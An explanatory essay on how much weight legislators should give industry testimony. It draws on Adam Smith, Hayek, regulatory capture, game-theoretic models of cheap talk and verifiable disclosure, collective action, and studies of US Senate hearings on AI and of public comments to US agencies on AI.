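# Industry Testimony to Legislators: What Producers Know, What They Say, and How Much Weight It Deserves

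## What producers know and what the public interest requires

Industry testimony is the information and argument that firms and their trade associations give to the people who write rules for them. It includes spoken evidence at hearings, letters on bills, comments on proposed regulations and replies to government consultations, all covered by the term "industry submission". Lawmakers want it because a firm knows what its product does and what it costs to make, and they mostly do not. This information asymmetry means they have to ask people who will gain or lose by the answer.

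Adam Smith gave the classic statement of this problem in 1776, at the end of the chapter on the rent of land in *An Inquiry Into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (Book I, chapter 11). He divides society into three "orders" by source of income: those who live by rent, by wages and by profit. He judges each order on whether its interest aligns with that of society and whether its members understand that interest.

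Rent rises as a country grows richer, so a landowner who knows his own interest cannot mislead the public by pursuing it. But he receives his income without labour or care, and the resulting indolence leaves him unable to work out what a regulation would do. Labourers also gain when society prospers, since wages are highest while the demand for labour keeps growing, and they suffer most when society declines. But they have no time to gather information and little education with which to judge it. Legislators hear them mainly when employers stir up their "clamour" for the employers' own purposes.

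Unlike the other two orders, the third, those who live by profit, has no steady stake in general prosperity, because in Smith's account the rate of profit is low in rich countries, high in poor ones, and highest in countries "going fastest to ruin". Smith thinks merchants and master manufacturers are sharper than most country gentlemen because they spend their lives on plans and projects, but they apply that sharpness to their own branch of business. Their advantage over the gentleman is therefore in "having a better knowledge of their own interest than he has of his", and Smith doesn't credit them with a similar advantage in knowing the public's interest.

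Dealers always want to widen the market and narrow the competition. A wider market may often suit the public too, but narrower competition never does, because it lets dealers raise their profits above the natural level at everyone else's expense. Adam Smith therefore advises legislators to examine any law dealers propose long and carefully, with "the most suspicious attention", before adopting it. He does not tell them to refuse whatever merchants ask for, and some proposals should survive the scrutiny.

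The argument is weakest where it exempts landowners from suspicion. Smith himself records in Book III that import restrictions on corn and cattle gave British cultivators a monopoly against their countrymen in bread and meat. He thought the benefit to agriculture was illusory, but a landowner who believed in it had good reason to argue for the restrictions in Parliament. Milton Friedman, in *Adam Smith's Relevance for 1976* (1976), added trade unions, school teachers and welfare recipients to the list of self-interested petitioners. The advice still holds, because it requires only that what the speaker wants differs from what the public needs, which can also be true of people who don't live by profit.

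### An early case of industry testimony

Book IV of the same work gives an example. Most European states had banned or taxed the export of gold and silver, believing that a country's wealth was its stock of precious metal. Merchants petitioned against the bans because bullion was often the best means of buying foreign goods. They argued that exporting bullion would not necessarily shrink the national stock, since a trader could resell the goods abroad at a profit and bring back more metal than he had sent out. They also argued that a ban could not work, because gold and silver are so small for their value that they are easy to smuggle, and that the government should watch the balance of trade instead.

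Smith sorted these arguments into the solid and the "sophistical". The merchants were right about smuggling and right that exporting bullion could benefit the country, but wrong that the stock of metal needed more government attention than the stock of any other useful commodity. They also drew an unsound conclusion from a correct calculation. If the exchange stood five per cent against England, an English merchant had to pay 105 ounces of silver for a bill worth 100 ounces in Holland. The merchants inferred that this extra cost worsened England's trade balance. Smith thought it probably had the opposite effect, because a high price of exchange works like a tax on foreign goods, so people buy fewer of them.

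The petitions still succeeded. France and England allowed the export of foreign coin and bullion and kept the ban only on their own coin. Their governments then turned to policing the balance of trade, which Smith considered more intricate than enforcing the old ban and "just equally fruitless". He blamed the nobles and country gentlemen who heard the petitions as much as the merchants who made them. The listeners knew that they did not understand trade, and everyone supposed that the merchants did. The merchants knew perfectly how trade enriched them, but knowing how it enriched the country "was no part of their business", and they considered the question only when they wanted a law changed.

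### Three kinds of knowledge

The merchants' argument mixed three kinds of knowledge that a committee does better to keep separate. The first is knowledge of the technology and its costs, such as how easily bullion crosses a border and what a bill on Amsterdam sells for. The second is knowledge of one's own interest, meaning which rule would leave the witness better off. The third is knowledge of the public interest, meaning which rule would be best for everyone it affects.

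A producer can know what a rule would cost and still stand to lose from one that benefits the public. Suppose, for example, that a bill would require manufacturers to run a safety test before selling a product, and one firm has already priced the test at $2 million. Suppose also that the test lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so the test is worth running on a plain count of costs and benefits. But if the firm would bear only a tenth of the losses, because the rest would fall on bystanders who could not recover them, its own expected saving is only $500,000, less than the test would cost it.

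| | Cost of the test | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $2 million | $0.5 million | loses $1.5 million |
| Everyone affected, firm included | $2 million | $5 million | gains $3 million |

The firm's engineer is probably the best witness on the $2 million cost, and may be the best on the half a percentage point as well. Its finance director can speak with authority about the $1.5 million loss. When either tells the committee that the test "isn't worth it", that is true only for the firm, and their expertise doesn't extend to whether the test is worth it for the public. The error can also favour regulation. A firm that already owns the testing laboratory would pay little under the new law while its smaller rivals paid the full $2 million, so it might sincerely recommend a test that did the public no good.

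A witness's bias, as the term is used here, is the distance between the rule the witness wants and the rule the legislator would want with the same information. An honest witness can have a large bias. Smith accused merchants of deceit and said they generally had an interest in it, but his more durable point is that their judgment, "even when given with the greatest candour", is less reliable about society's interest than about their own. People think hardest about what they deal with every day. The manager who has spent a year getting the test budget approved has the $2 million clearly in mind, but may never have had reason to estimate the bystanders' losses.

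The listener's good faith is no protection either. In the Book I passage, "honest conviction" describes the country gentleman. Merchants persuaded him to give up his own interest and the public's because he sincerely believed that their interest was the public's. So a candid witness can convince a conscientious legislator of a false account of the public interest.

### Facts that only producers hold

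Lawmakers should still listen to producers. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) distinguished scientific knowledge, the general rules that a panel of well-chosen experts might command, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Almost everyone has some knowledge of the second kind that nobody else has. His everyday examples are a shipper who fills tramp steamers that would otherwise return empty, an estate agent who knows of a passing opportunity, and a person who notices an idle machine.

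Hayek argued that a central authority cannot simply collect this knowledge, because it reaches the centre as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other respects. A decision may depend on those differences. In the safety example, an official survey might report an average test cost of $2 million but miss that only one laboratory can run the test and that it has a two-year queue. A legislature that refused to hear from the industry would learn about the queue after the law took effect. Hayek held that such knowledge can be used only if the people who have it make the decision or take an active part in it.

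He was writing about central planning, however, and his remedy was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. Testimony is a less reliable source of information, because a trader who misjudges the scarcity of tin loses money, while a witness who overstates the cost of a rule may lose nothing and even gain. The essay is a strong argument that producers hold facts a regulator needs, but it gives no assurance that they will report those facts accurately when a law depends on them. It also suggests that legislators would need less testimony if a law set the required result and let firms choose how to achieve it.

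Smith held both halves of this view. In Book IV he wrote that every individual can judge "in his local situation" much better than any statesman where to employ his capital, and his remark about an invisible hand comes from the same discussion. His suspicion in Book I concerns the same people when they ask for laws. A manufacturer deciding what to produce has to satisfy customers who can go elsewhere, but a law he requests may stop them from leaving.

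### The public interest and its capture

All of this assumes there is a public interest to compare the witness's interest with, and scholars disagree about how to identify it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe two main candidates: what democratic majorities or their elected representatives repeatedly choose, and a welfare economics calculation like the one in the table above. But voters may reject a test that passes the calculation or insist on one that fails it. Friedman doubted the calculation itself. He argued that almost any transaction affects third parties, so anyone can claim that an intervention serves the public, and there are "no widely accepted objective criteria" for evaluating such claims.

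Carpenter also suggests, in ProMarket, reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. This gives a usable standard for judging an agency but helps legislators less, because they are still deciding what the statute should say.

Here "public interest" means what would serve the people affected by a rule as a group, including those who have no one testifying for them. The definition does not settle how to weigh one person's loss against another's, a question that elected representatives have a claim to decide and expert witnesses do not.

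Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own efforts, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter and Moss, whose definition this follows, set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that an industry profits from a rule is not enough to prove capture, because a good rule may also benefit the firms it governs.

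Carpenter and Moss illustrate the standard with a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to eventually take the "railroad view of things". Later writers cited the letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

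They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of a regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. If a firm uses an accurate cost figure to persuade a committee to drop a useless test, that is not capture, however much the firm saves.

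*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that information asymmetry, rapid innovation and concentrated resources all raise the danger of regulatory capture, and gives digital platforms and AI tools as prime examples. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one". It adds that AI may threaten the economic interests of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, so they too have a stake in the rules.

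### The channels

Firms reach lawmakers by several routes that differ in who can see a statement, whether the speaker is under oath and whether anyone can respond. The table shows the usual practice in the United States and, for consultations, the European Union, but individual legislatures and agencies vary.

| Channel | Publicity | Oath | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | Usually open, with a published record | At the chair's discretion; uncommon in hearings on bills | Members ask questions; opposing witnesses may sit on the same panel |
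| Letter on a bill | Varies; committee staff often list supporters and opponents | None | Opponents can write their own letters, if they know what to answer |
| Notice and comment | Agencies generally post comments online | None | The agency must respond to significant points; some agencies add a round for reply comments |
| Consultation | The European Commission generally publishes responses | None | The Commission summarises responses and need not answer each one |
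| Private meeting | At most a log of who met whom and on what subject | None | None, unless the official seeks out the other side |

Notice and comment is the US procedure by which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider written public comments before making it final. It puts more pressure on the agency than the other channels do, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Commenters face less pressure, since a firm that files a long technical comment on the last day of the period may leave its critics no time to respond.

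These differences affect the three kinds of knowledge differently. An oath, where there is one, discourages a witness from misstating the $2 million. It does little about a sincere belief that the test is not worth having, because stating a mistaken opinion in good faith is not perjury. Publicity also helps with the cost figure, because a rival or a testing laboratory can see it and dispute it. The chance for others to reply matters most for claims about the public interest, because it may be the only point at which someone mentions the bystanders. A private meeting offers none of these checks, but it is where a firm can most easily share a trade secret that the official needs to know, which is one reason officials still hold such meetings.

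## What a legislator can learn from a witness with a stake

A legislator who knows what a witness wants can still learn from the testimony by asking which facts would have led the witness to say those words. Since about 1980, economists have worked out how much can be learned this way, using models in which a "sender" (here, a firm) holds information and a "receiver" (the legislator) makes a decision.

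### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no expense or penalty for making it and nobody can check it. A firm's opinion that a bill goes too far is cheap talk, and so are many forecasts of what a rule would do to an industry. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

Suppose the right strictness of a rule is a number between 0 (no restriction) and 1 (a ban), with every value equally likely. Only the firm knows the number. The legislator wants the rule to match it, and the loss from a mismatch grows with the square of the gap. The firm wants a rule more lenient than the right one by a fixed amount b, its bias, which both sides know. The firm makes a statement, and the legislator then sets the rule that looks best given that statement.

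Suppose b is 0.1 and the firm knows the right strictness is 0.6. If the legislator believed whatever number the firm named, the firm would say 0.5 and get exactly the rule it wanted. Adding 0.1 back to every number doesn't help, because the firm would then say 0.4. Each further correction would lead to a further understatement, so no exact number is credible.

Vaguer statements can be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, the sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which one the truth lies in. An equilibrium is a pattern of speaking and listening that neither side gains by abandoning. With b at 0.1, the firm has two credible messages. "Low risk" means the right strictness is between 0 and 0.7, and "high risk" means it is between 0.7 and 1. The legislator responds with the midpoint, 0.35 or 0.85.

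The boundary falls at 0.7 because a firm there is indifferent between the two messages. It wants a rule of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both 0.35 and 0.85. Firms below 0.7 prefer the lenient rule and firms above it prefer the strict one, so neither group has a reason to send the wrong message. A boundary at 0.5 would fail because the two rules would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a firm at 0.55, which wants 0.45, would do better by saying "low risk" even though its product belonged in the other group.

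Dean's (2017) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, derive the general rule for a sender who wants a lower action. The sender must be indifferent at every boundary between intervals, so each interval is shorter than the one below it by 4b, where b is the sender's bias. With N intervals, the top one has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. That length must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 and four a bias below 1/24.

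| Firm's bias b | Credible messages | Boundaries | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | six, closer together near 1 | 0.003 |

The table assumes the most informative equilibrium for each bias. A legislator who hears nothing useful sets the rule at 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.083. If a firm with a bias of 0.1 sends one of two vague messages, the error falls to 0.031. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the legislator learns nothing, even though both sides still agree that riskier products need stricter rules.

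The firm is also worse off because of its lack of credibility. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, that in this quadratic case the sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b². So before it learns the facts, a biased firm would also prefer the arrangement in which its testimony reveals more.

The message that goes against the firm's interest is more precise. "High risk" narrows the truth to an interval of 0.3, while "low risk" leaves an interval of 0.7 that includes some fairly dangerous products. No firm with a safe product wants to say "high risk", so a legislator who hears it can rule out most of the range. But the firm makes no sacrifice by saying it. When the right strictness is 0.8, the firm wants 0.7, so it prefers a rule of 0.85 to one of 0.35.

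This pattern depends on the firm already knowing the answer. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied a sender who must first spend resources to get information. In the same uniform-quadratic setting, he found that a sender biased towards high actions can convey more precise information when recommending a high action, which serves its interest, than when recommending a low one.

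The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. If legislators ignore all testimony, firms have no reason to make it informative, so legislators are right to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that the most informative equilibrium is the natural one to expect. Wolitzky describes later support for this from Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who ask whether the sender with the most damaging facts would gain by confessing. In the example, legislators who ignored everyone would set a rule of 0.5. A firm at 1 wants 0.9, so it would rather confess and accept a ban. In the two-message equilibrium, the same firm gets 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than a ban is, so it would not confess.

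A legislator can sometimes do better by letting the firm write the rule than by listening to it and then deciding. If a firm with a bias of 0.1 wrote the rule, the rule would always be 0.1 too lenient, a squared error of 0.01. That is a third of the error from listening and then deciding. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites a general version of this result by Dessein, who showed that a decision-maker should prefer cheap talk, in which the firm only advises, to full delegation only when the conflict of interest is large enough. In this example, the bias would have to be above about 0.29. The result gives some formal backing to Hayek's view that people with local knowledge should take part in decisions, but it relies on the legislator knowing that the bias is small. A firm with a bias of 0.5 would produce an error of up to 0.25 if it wrote the rule.

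Cheap talk fails completely when the witness wants the same answer whatever the facts are. A firm that would oppose a bill even if its product were lethal tells the committee nothing by opposing it. Such a witness can still be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes, but the buyer will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a firm that opposes two proposed duties equally might be believable about which would prevent more accidents. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, since even a slight preference between the options could determine what the speaker says. Most firms would have such a preference, because they would find one duty cheaper than the other.

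### Evidence a firm can withhold but not fake

An authenticated test result differs from an opinion because the firm can withhold it but cannot alter it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed this kind of verifiable disclosure in what he called persuasion games, and one of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. In his main model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them or be vague, but he cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom showed that in every reasonable equilibrium the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

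Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, and legislators at first treat a silent firm as average, at 0.5. Every firm with a score above 0.5 then publishes it. The silent firms now average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. The average of the remaining firms falls to 0.125, and the process continues until legislators can infer that a silent firm has the worst possible score.

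Milgrom's proof is shorter, and he credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. A firm can always prove its exact score, so it will never accept an estimate below that score. A rational legislator's estimates must also be right on average, so they can be too high for some firms only if they are too low for others. Since no firm accepts an estimate that is too low, every estimate must be right.

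This argument does not depend on the size of the firm's bias. Even a firm that wants no regulation still discloses everything, though its unverifiable claims would be worthless. If the argument held in practice, a committee would do better to ask for documents than to look for candid witnesses.

But it needs strong assumptions. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information whose release would not affect the firm's earnings. A central idea in the literature that followed him is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information to hold back.

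Suppose there is a 50% chance that the firm has a test score, and a firm without one cannot prove it. Let t be the lowest score that a firm would publish. A silent firm either has no score, in which case its product is worth 0.5 on average, or is hiding a score below t, in which case the average is t/2. The firm publishes whenever its score beats the legislator's estimate for a silent firm, so t has to equal that estimate:

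t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t = 1, so t is about 0.41. A firm with a score therefore hides it about 41% of the time, and about 29% of silent firms are hiding something. The legislator's estimate of 0.41 is right for silent firms as a group, but it is too low for those with no score, which average 0.5, and far too high for those hiding one, which average 0.21.

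As a legislator becomes more certain that a firm has run tests, the firm can hide less, but the improvement is slow. If the chance that the firm has a score rises to 90%, the cutoff falls to 0.24, and at 99% the firm can still hide the worst 9% of scores. A firm can also hide bad results when the legislator doesn't know how much evidence it holds. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives an example in which the listener does not know how long a trading record is, so the sender can present a shorter one that leaves out poor returns. A manufacturer could do the same with an incident log if nobody outside the company knew when the log began.

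Disclosure may also have a cost, such as an outside auditor's fee or the loss of a trade secret. If that cost is equivalent to 0.1 on the scale, the firm publishes only scores above 0.2. Silent firms then average 0.1, so publishing a score of 0.2 would raise the estimate by 0.1, which only offsets the cost. Small costs do not always have this effect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling fails only if some firms would be worse off disclosing, after the cost, than they would be if they revealed the worst possible news for free.

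Another obstacle, especially relevant to legislatures, is the limited time to hear evidence. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k facts out of a larger number, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but never learns what the unreported facts are. A witness with five minutes to speak and forty test results to choose from is in much the same position as the salesman.

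The other obstacle is that legislators often choose among a few options. Unravelling works because slightly better news always brings a slightly better response, but slightly better news may not change a vote on an exemption. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) gives an example about a product and an optional add-on that is easy to adapt. Suppose a committee will exempt a product if its expected score is at least 0.75. Every firm with a score from 0.5 to 1 can choose to certify only that it scored "at least 0.5". The average of that group is 0.75, so the committee exempts them all, including a product at 0.6 that it would have rejected had it known the score. Firms above 0.75 already get the exemption, so they gain nothing by saying more.

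Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in this game, but so are outcomes with a good deal of withholding, and the theory does not predict which will occur. The committee could avoid the bad outcome by refusing to exempt anyone who gave only a lower bound, but it would have to be willing to reject products that are acceptable on average.

### When lying has a price

Cheap talk, where a false statement has no downside for the sender, and verifiable disclosure, where a false statement is impossible, are two extremes. Kartik studied the cases in between, where the sender can misstate the facts but larger misstatements have a larger downside. He lists several such downsides: a later audit may bring a penalty, falsifying accounts takes effort, and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying even when it has no other consequences for them.

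Kartik's main finding is that nearly every sender exaggerates, even though exaggerating has a downside for the sender and the receiver expects it. A firm that wants a committee to believe that compliance is expensive might report a true cost of $2 million as $3 million. Legislators who understand the practice would mark the figure back down to $2 million, so they are not deceived on average. But if an honest firm reported its true cost of $2 million, they would mark that down too and wrongly conclude that its cost was lower.

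The correction works for low-cost firms, whose inflated claims still differ from one another. At the top of the range, claims bunch together because there is a limit to what a firm can plausibly say. Legislators then can't distinguish an expensive rule from a ruinous one. As in the cheap talk example, the firm's statements are least informative when they most support its case. Raising the cost of lying reduces both the exaggeration and the bunching, and when that cost is very high, the firm comes close to telling the truth in equilibrium. A higher cost of lying also weakens the case for letting the firm decide. In Kartik's leading example, once lying costs are not too small, listening to the firm can be better than delegating to it, however large the conflict of interest is.

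Laboratory evidence gives some support to this middle position. Kartik notes that experimenters often find "overcommunication", meaning that subjects reveal more of the truth than the cheap talk model predicts. Lobbyists and executives may behave differently, since they do this for a living and have more money at stake.

A witness who expects to return to the same committee has another reason to be accurate. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people become credible by being accurate repeatedly, so even a hostile witness has reason to tell the truth for a while. The paper also describes when such a witness gains more by using that reputation to mislead. If a trade association's future credibility is worth $10 million to it and a misleading answer on one bill is worth $40 million, years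 of accurate answers on smaller matters are a poor guide to whether it will tell the truth about that bill. A good record therefore deserves the most weight when the stakes are about as high as they were when the witness earned it.

Concern for reputation can also distort an honest witness's advice. An engineer who has found that a proposed test is useless may hesitate to say so if she fears it will make her sound like a company loyalist and lead the committee to discount the rest of her testimony. A legislator who rewarded witnesses for criticising their own industry would get more criticism, but some of it would be insincere.

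### Rival witnesses

The usual remedy for a biased witness is to call another with the opposite bias. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works for verifiable information. If the decision-maker reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, a single interested party may be enough, because scepticism alone forces disclosure. For a decision-maker who lacks this understanding, competition between interested parties is not generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

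Legislators can draw conclusions from what a witness leaves out only if they know which facts are relevant, which is a demanding condition. Those who have never heard of the queue at the only testing laboratory will not notice when a witness fails to mention it. An opponent of the witness who knows about the queue and wants it known can tell them, so they do not need to understand laboratories themselves.

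*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a result by Milgrom and Roberts that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some sender (here, a witness) wants it known. Five manufacturers on a panel don't meet this condition when all their products share a defect, even if they compete fiercely for customers. A consumer group might want the defect known, but it would also need evidence of it.

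Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can reduce what people learn. In their example, two drug companies each choose whether to reveal how well their own drug works for each consumer. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given person. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and half buy only if the chance that it works well exceeds 50%. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious consumers learn that a drug works well for them. But if only one company reveals, it sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, because most consumers learn that the first drug won't work well for them and half of them buy the other. So each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they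 would reveal everything.

If each company can also publish evidence about the other's drug, each wants to expose its rival, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness, which roughly requires that any one sender can supply as much information as all of them could together. Competition is guaranteed to produce no less information than collusion, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if this condition holds. It fails when firms can test only their own products, or when contracts forbid them to publish tests of a competitor's.

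Their result rests on assumptions that lobbying often violates: evidence is free to produce, everyone sees it, and all the witnesses present it at the same time. If witnesses speak in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking further revelations from the others. The model also rules out a witness who drowns out useful evidence with useless messages.

In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) added witnesses to a model like Dye's, where a witness without evidence cannot prove that it has none. A second witness can affect how much the first reveals only if disclosing or concealing evidence is costly. Even without such costs, the second witness adds whatever evidence it discloses itself.

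If concealment is costly, a second informed witness makes the first more forthcoming. A firm may hide a bad result despite the cost because silence leaves legislators with too favourable a view. Another informed witness will on average move them closer to the truth, so the firm gains less from hiding the result. These costs include fines, such as the $70 million that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims.

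When disclosure is costly, the effect reverses, and a second witness makes a firm less likely to disclose. A firm with a moderately good result knows that silence makes it look worse than it is, but it expects the other witness to correct part of the error at no charge, so it stays silent to save money. Kartik and colleagues show that the decision-maker can end up worse off with the extra witness, even one biased in the opposite direction. This suggests that a committee should make evidence cheap to submit before it adds witnesses.

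Rivals can also help when testimony is cheap talk. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which two witnesses both know the truth and the receiver responds to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike. Neither witness gains by lying if the other tells the truth. But a legislature would have to be willing to pass a rule that nobody wanted whenever experts disagreed, and firms that agreed on a false story beforehand would never trigger the penalty.

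### How well these assumptions fit a hearing

Some of the models' assumptions fit legislative testimony well. Legislators usually know which way a firm leans, since few companies ask for higher costs without a reason. A single submission often contains both opinions and long-range forecasts, which are close to cheap talk, and audited accounts or independent laboratory results, which are close to verifiable evidence. Legislators also have little time, like the buyer in Milgrom's model who can absorb only a few facts.

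The size of the bias is much harder to know than its direction. Suppose a legislator believes that b is 0.1 and sets a rule of 0.35 after hearing "low risk" and 0.85 after hearing "high risk", but the firm's true bias is 0.3. The firm will say "low risk" whenever the right strictness is below 0.9, while the legislator expects to hear it only below 0.7. Products the firm calls "low risk" need a rule of 0.45 on average, so the legislator's rule is on average 0.1 too lenient. The legislator can't detect the error from the testimony, because the firm uses the same two phrases with either bias.

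A committee also differs from a single receiver trying to find the right number, because its members disagree about the aim, some have constituents who work for the firm, and they may have decided how to vote before the hearing. The scepticism Milgrom describes is hard to maintain in public, because the committee would have to tell a witness that it will assume the worst about every document it has not seen. It would also have to treat a small company that never ran the test the same way as a large one that hid the result.

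The models differ most from a real hearing in how much the witness knows. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows exactly which decision is right. A real firm, like Smith's merchants, may know its own costs but only guess at the effect on everyone else, and with a new product nobody may know. The models explain how a biased witness distorts the truth, but a sincere witness can also be wrong, and then a legislator who corrects for bias is adjusting an estimate that was wrong to begin with.

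Firms can also partly choose what they know. Pei found that a sender who has to pay for information always passes on everything it gathers, so a vague answer may come from a witness who chose not to look further. The Dye example assumed a 50% chance that the firm had a score. If the firm could instead run a free test in secret, it would publish any score above 0.41 and otherwise stay silent. Legislators' estimate would then average 0.59, compared with 0.41 if the firm didn't test. Legislators who realised this would assume that every silent firm had tested, and unravelling would begin again.

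A law that forced firms to publish every result would remove this incentive to test. If everyone knew that a firm had not tested, the fair estimate of its score would be the average, 0.5, which is also what the firm could expect to score if it did test. It would expect to gain nothing from testing, so even a small fee could deter it. A legislature that wants the information may therefore have to require testing as well as disclosure.

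When a firm controls the test, its design matters too. Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied a sender who designs a quality test, may get no evidence from it, and can pretend to have none. When the test often fails to produce evidence, the sender chooses a pass-fail test. A committee that hears that a product "passed" would then learn that its quality exceeded a threshold the firm had picked.

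## Who supplies evidence to lawmakers and whether it changes rules

The models of testimony all start with a witness who has already appeared. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests seldom send one. Suppose a safety rule would cost five manufacturers $10 million each and save 50 million customers $2 each. The customers' total gain of $100 million is twice the manufacturers' loss. But each manufacturer should be willing to pay up to $500,000 for a lobbying campaign that it expects to cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points. A campaign that raised the chance by five points would be worth only 10 cents to each customer.

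Those 10 cents add up to $5 million, but no customer has a reason to contribute, because one who pays nothing still gets the $2 if the rule passes. Firms are also tempted to let their rivals pay, but in a group of five, one member may gain enough to fund the whole campaign itself. Olson argued that large groups overcome the problem mainly by compelling people to join or by offering members something outsiders can't get, such as cheap insurance or a trade journal.

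The theory is better at predicting how much effort people put into a comment than whether they comment at all. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies about AI. More than 8,000 came from individuals, most of whom had little to gain, but they wrote less than two pages each.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff observed in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is puzzling if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff argued that lobbyists give these allies free labour, such as policy analysis, draft wording and information about how colleagues will vote. Suppose a legislator cares equally about speeding up permits for data centres and protecting children from harmful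 chatbots, and each bill needs 200 hours of staff work. If an industry group supplies 150 of the hours for the permits bill, the office needs to find only 50, and that bill will probably move first.

The group in this example has influenced which problem the office works on without anyone misleading the legislator, so discounting its claims for bias would not help. Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described a similar approach in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote builds trust with members and their staff, which Krovi called "incredibly powerful". Nonprofits such as the fund can use this method too, but sceptics in the same article doubted that nonprofits and academics could keep up with the industry.

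### Who gets heard

Congressional committees choose their witnesses, so a witness list reflects what legislators want to hear as well as who wants to speak. A panel full of executives, for example, may show only that the chair wanted to question executives. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It found that some types of witness supplied more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they called.

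Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They produced about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, whom Leach sorted by the interest they represented:

- Eight came from technology companies, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft.
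- Three combined an industry role with academic or AI ethics work, and two had left the industry.
- Three represented news and broadcasting businesses.
- Four were academics, one of them with a background in civil society.
- One was New Hampshire's secretary of state.

The technology industry's share is therefore 38%, or 62% including people with mixed or past ties. Leach's text gives ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the paper's table. Nobody appeared for a labour union or a consumer organisation. The companies did not all want the same thing. Two of the eight, Reality Defender and Deep Media, sell tools for detecting deepfakes, so a law against deepfakes could bring them customers.

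Leach found three recurring ideas in the testimony: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' success serves American values. Senators repeated these ideas, sometimes without the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that his company's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or address climate change. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

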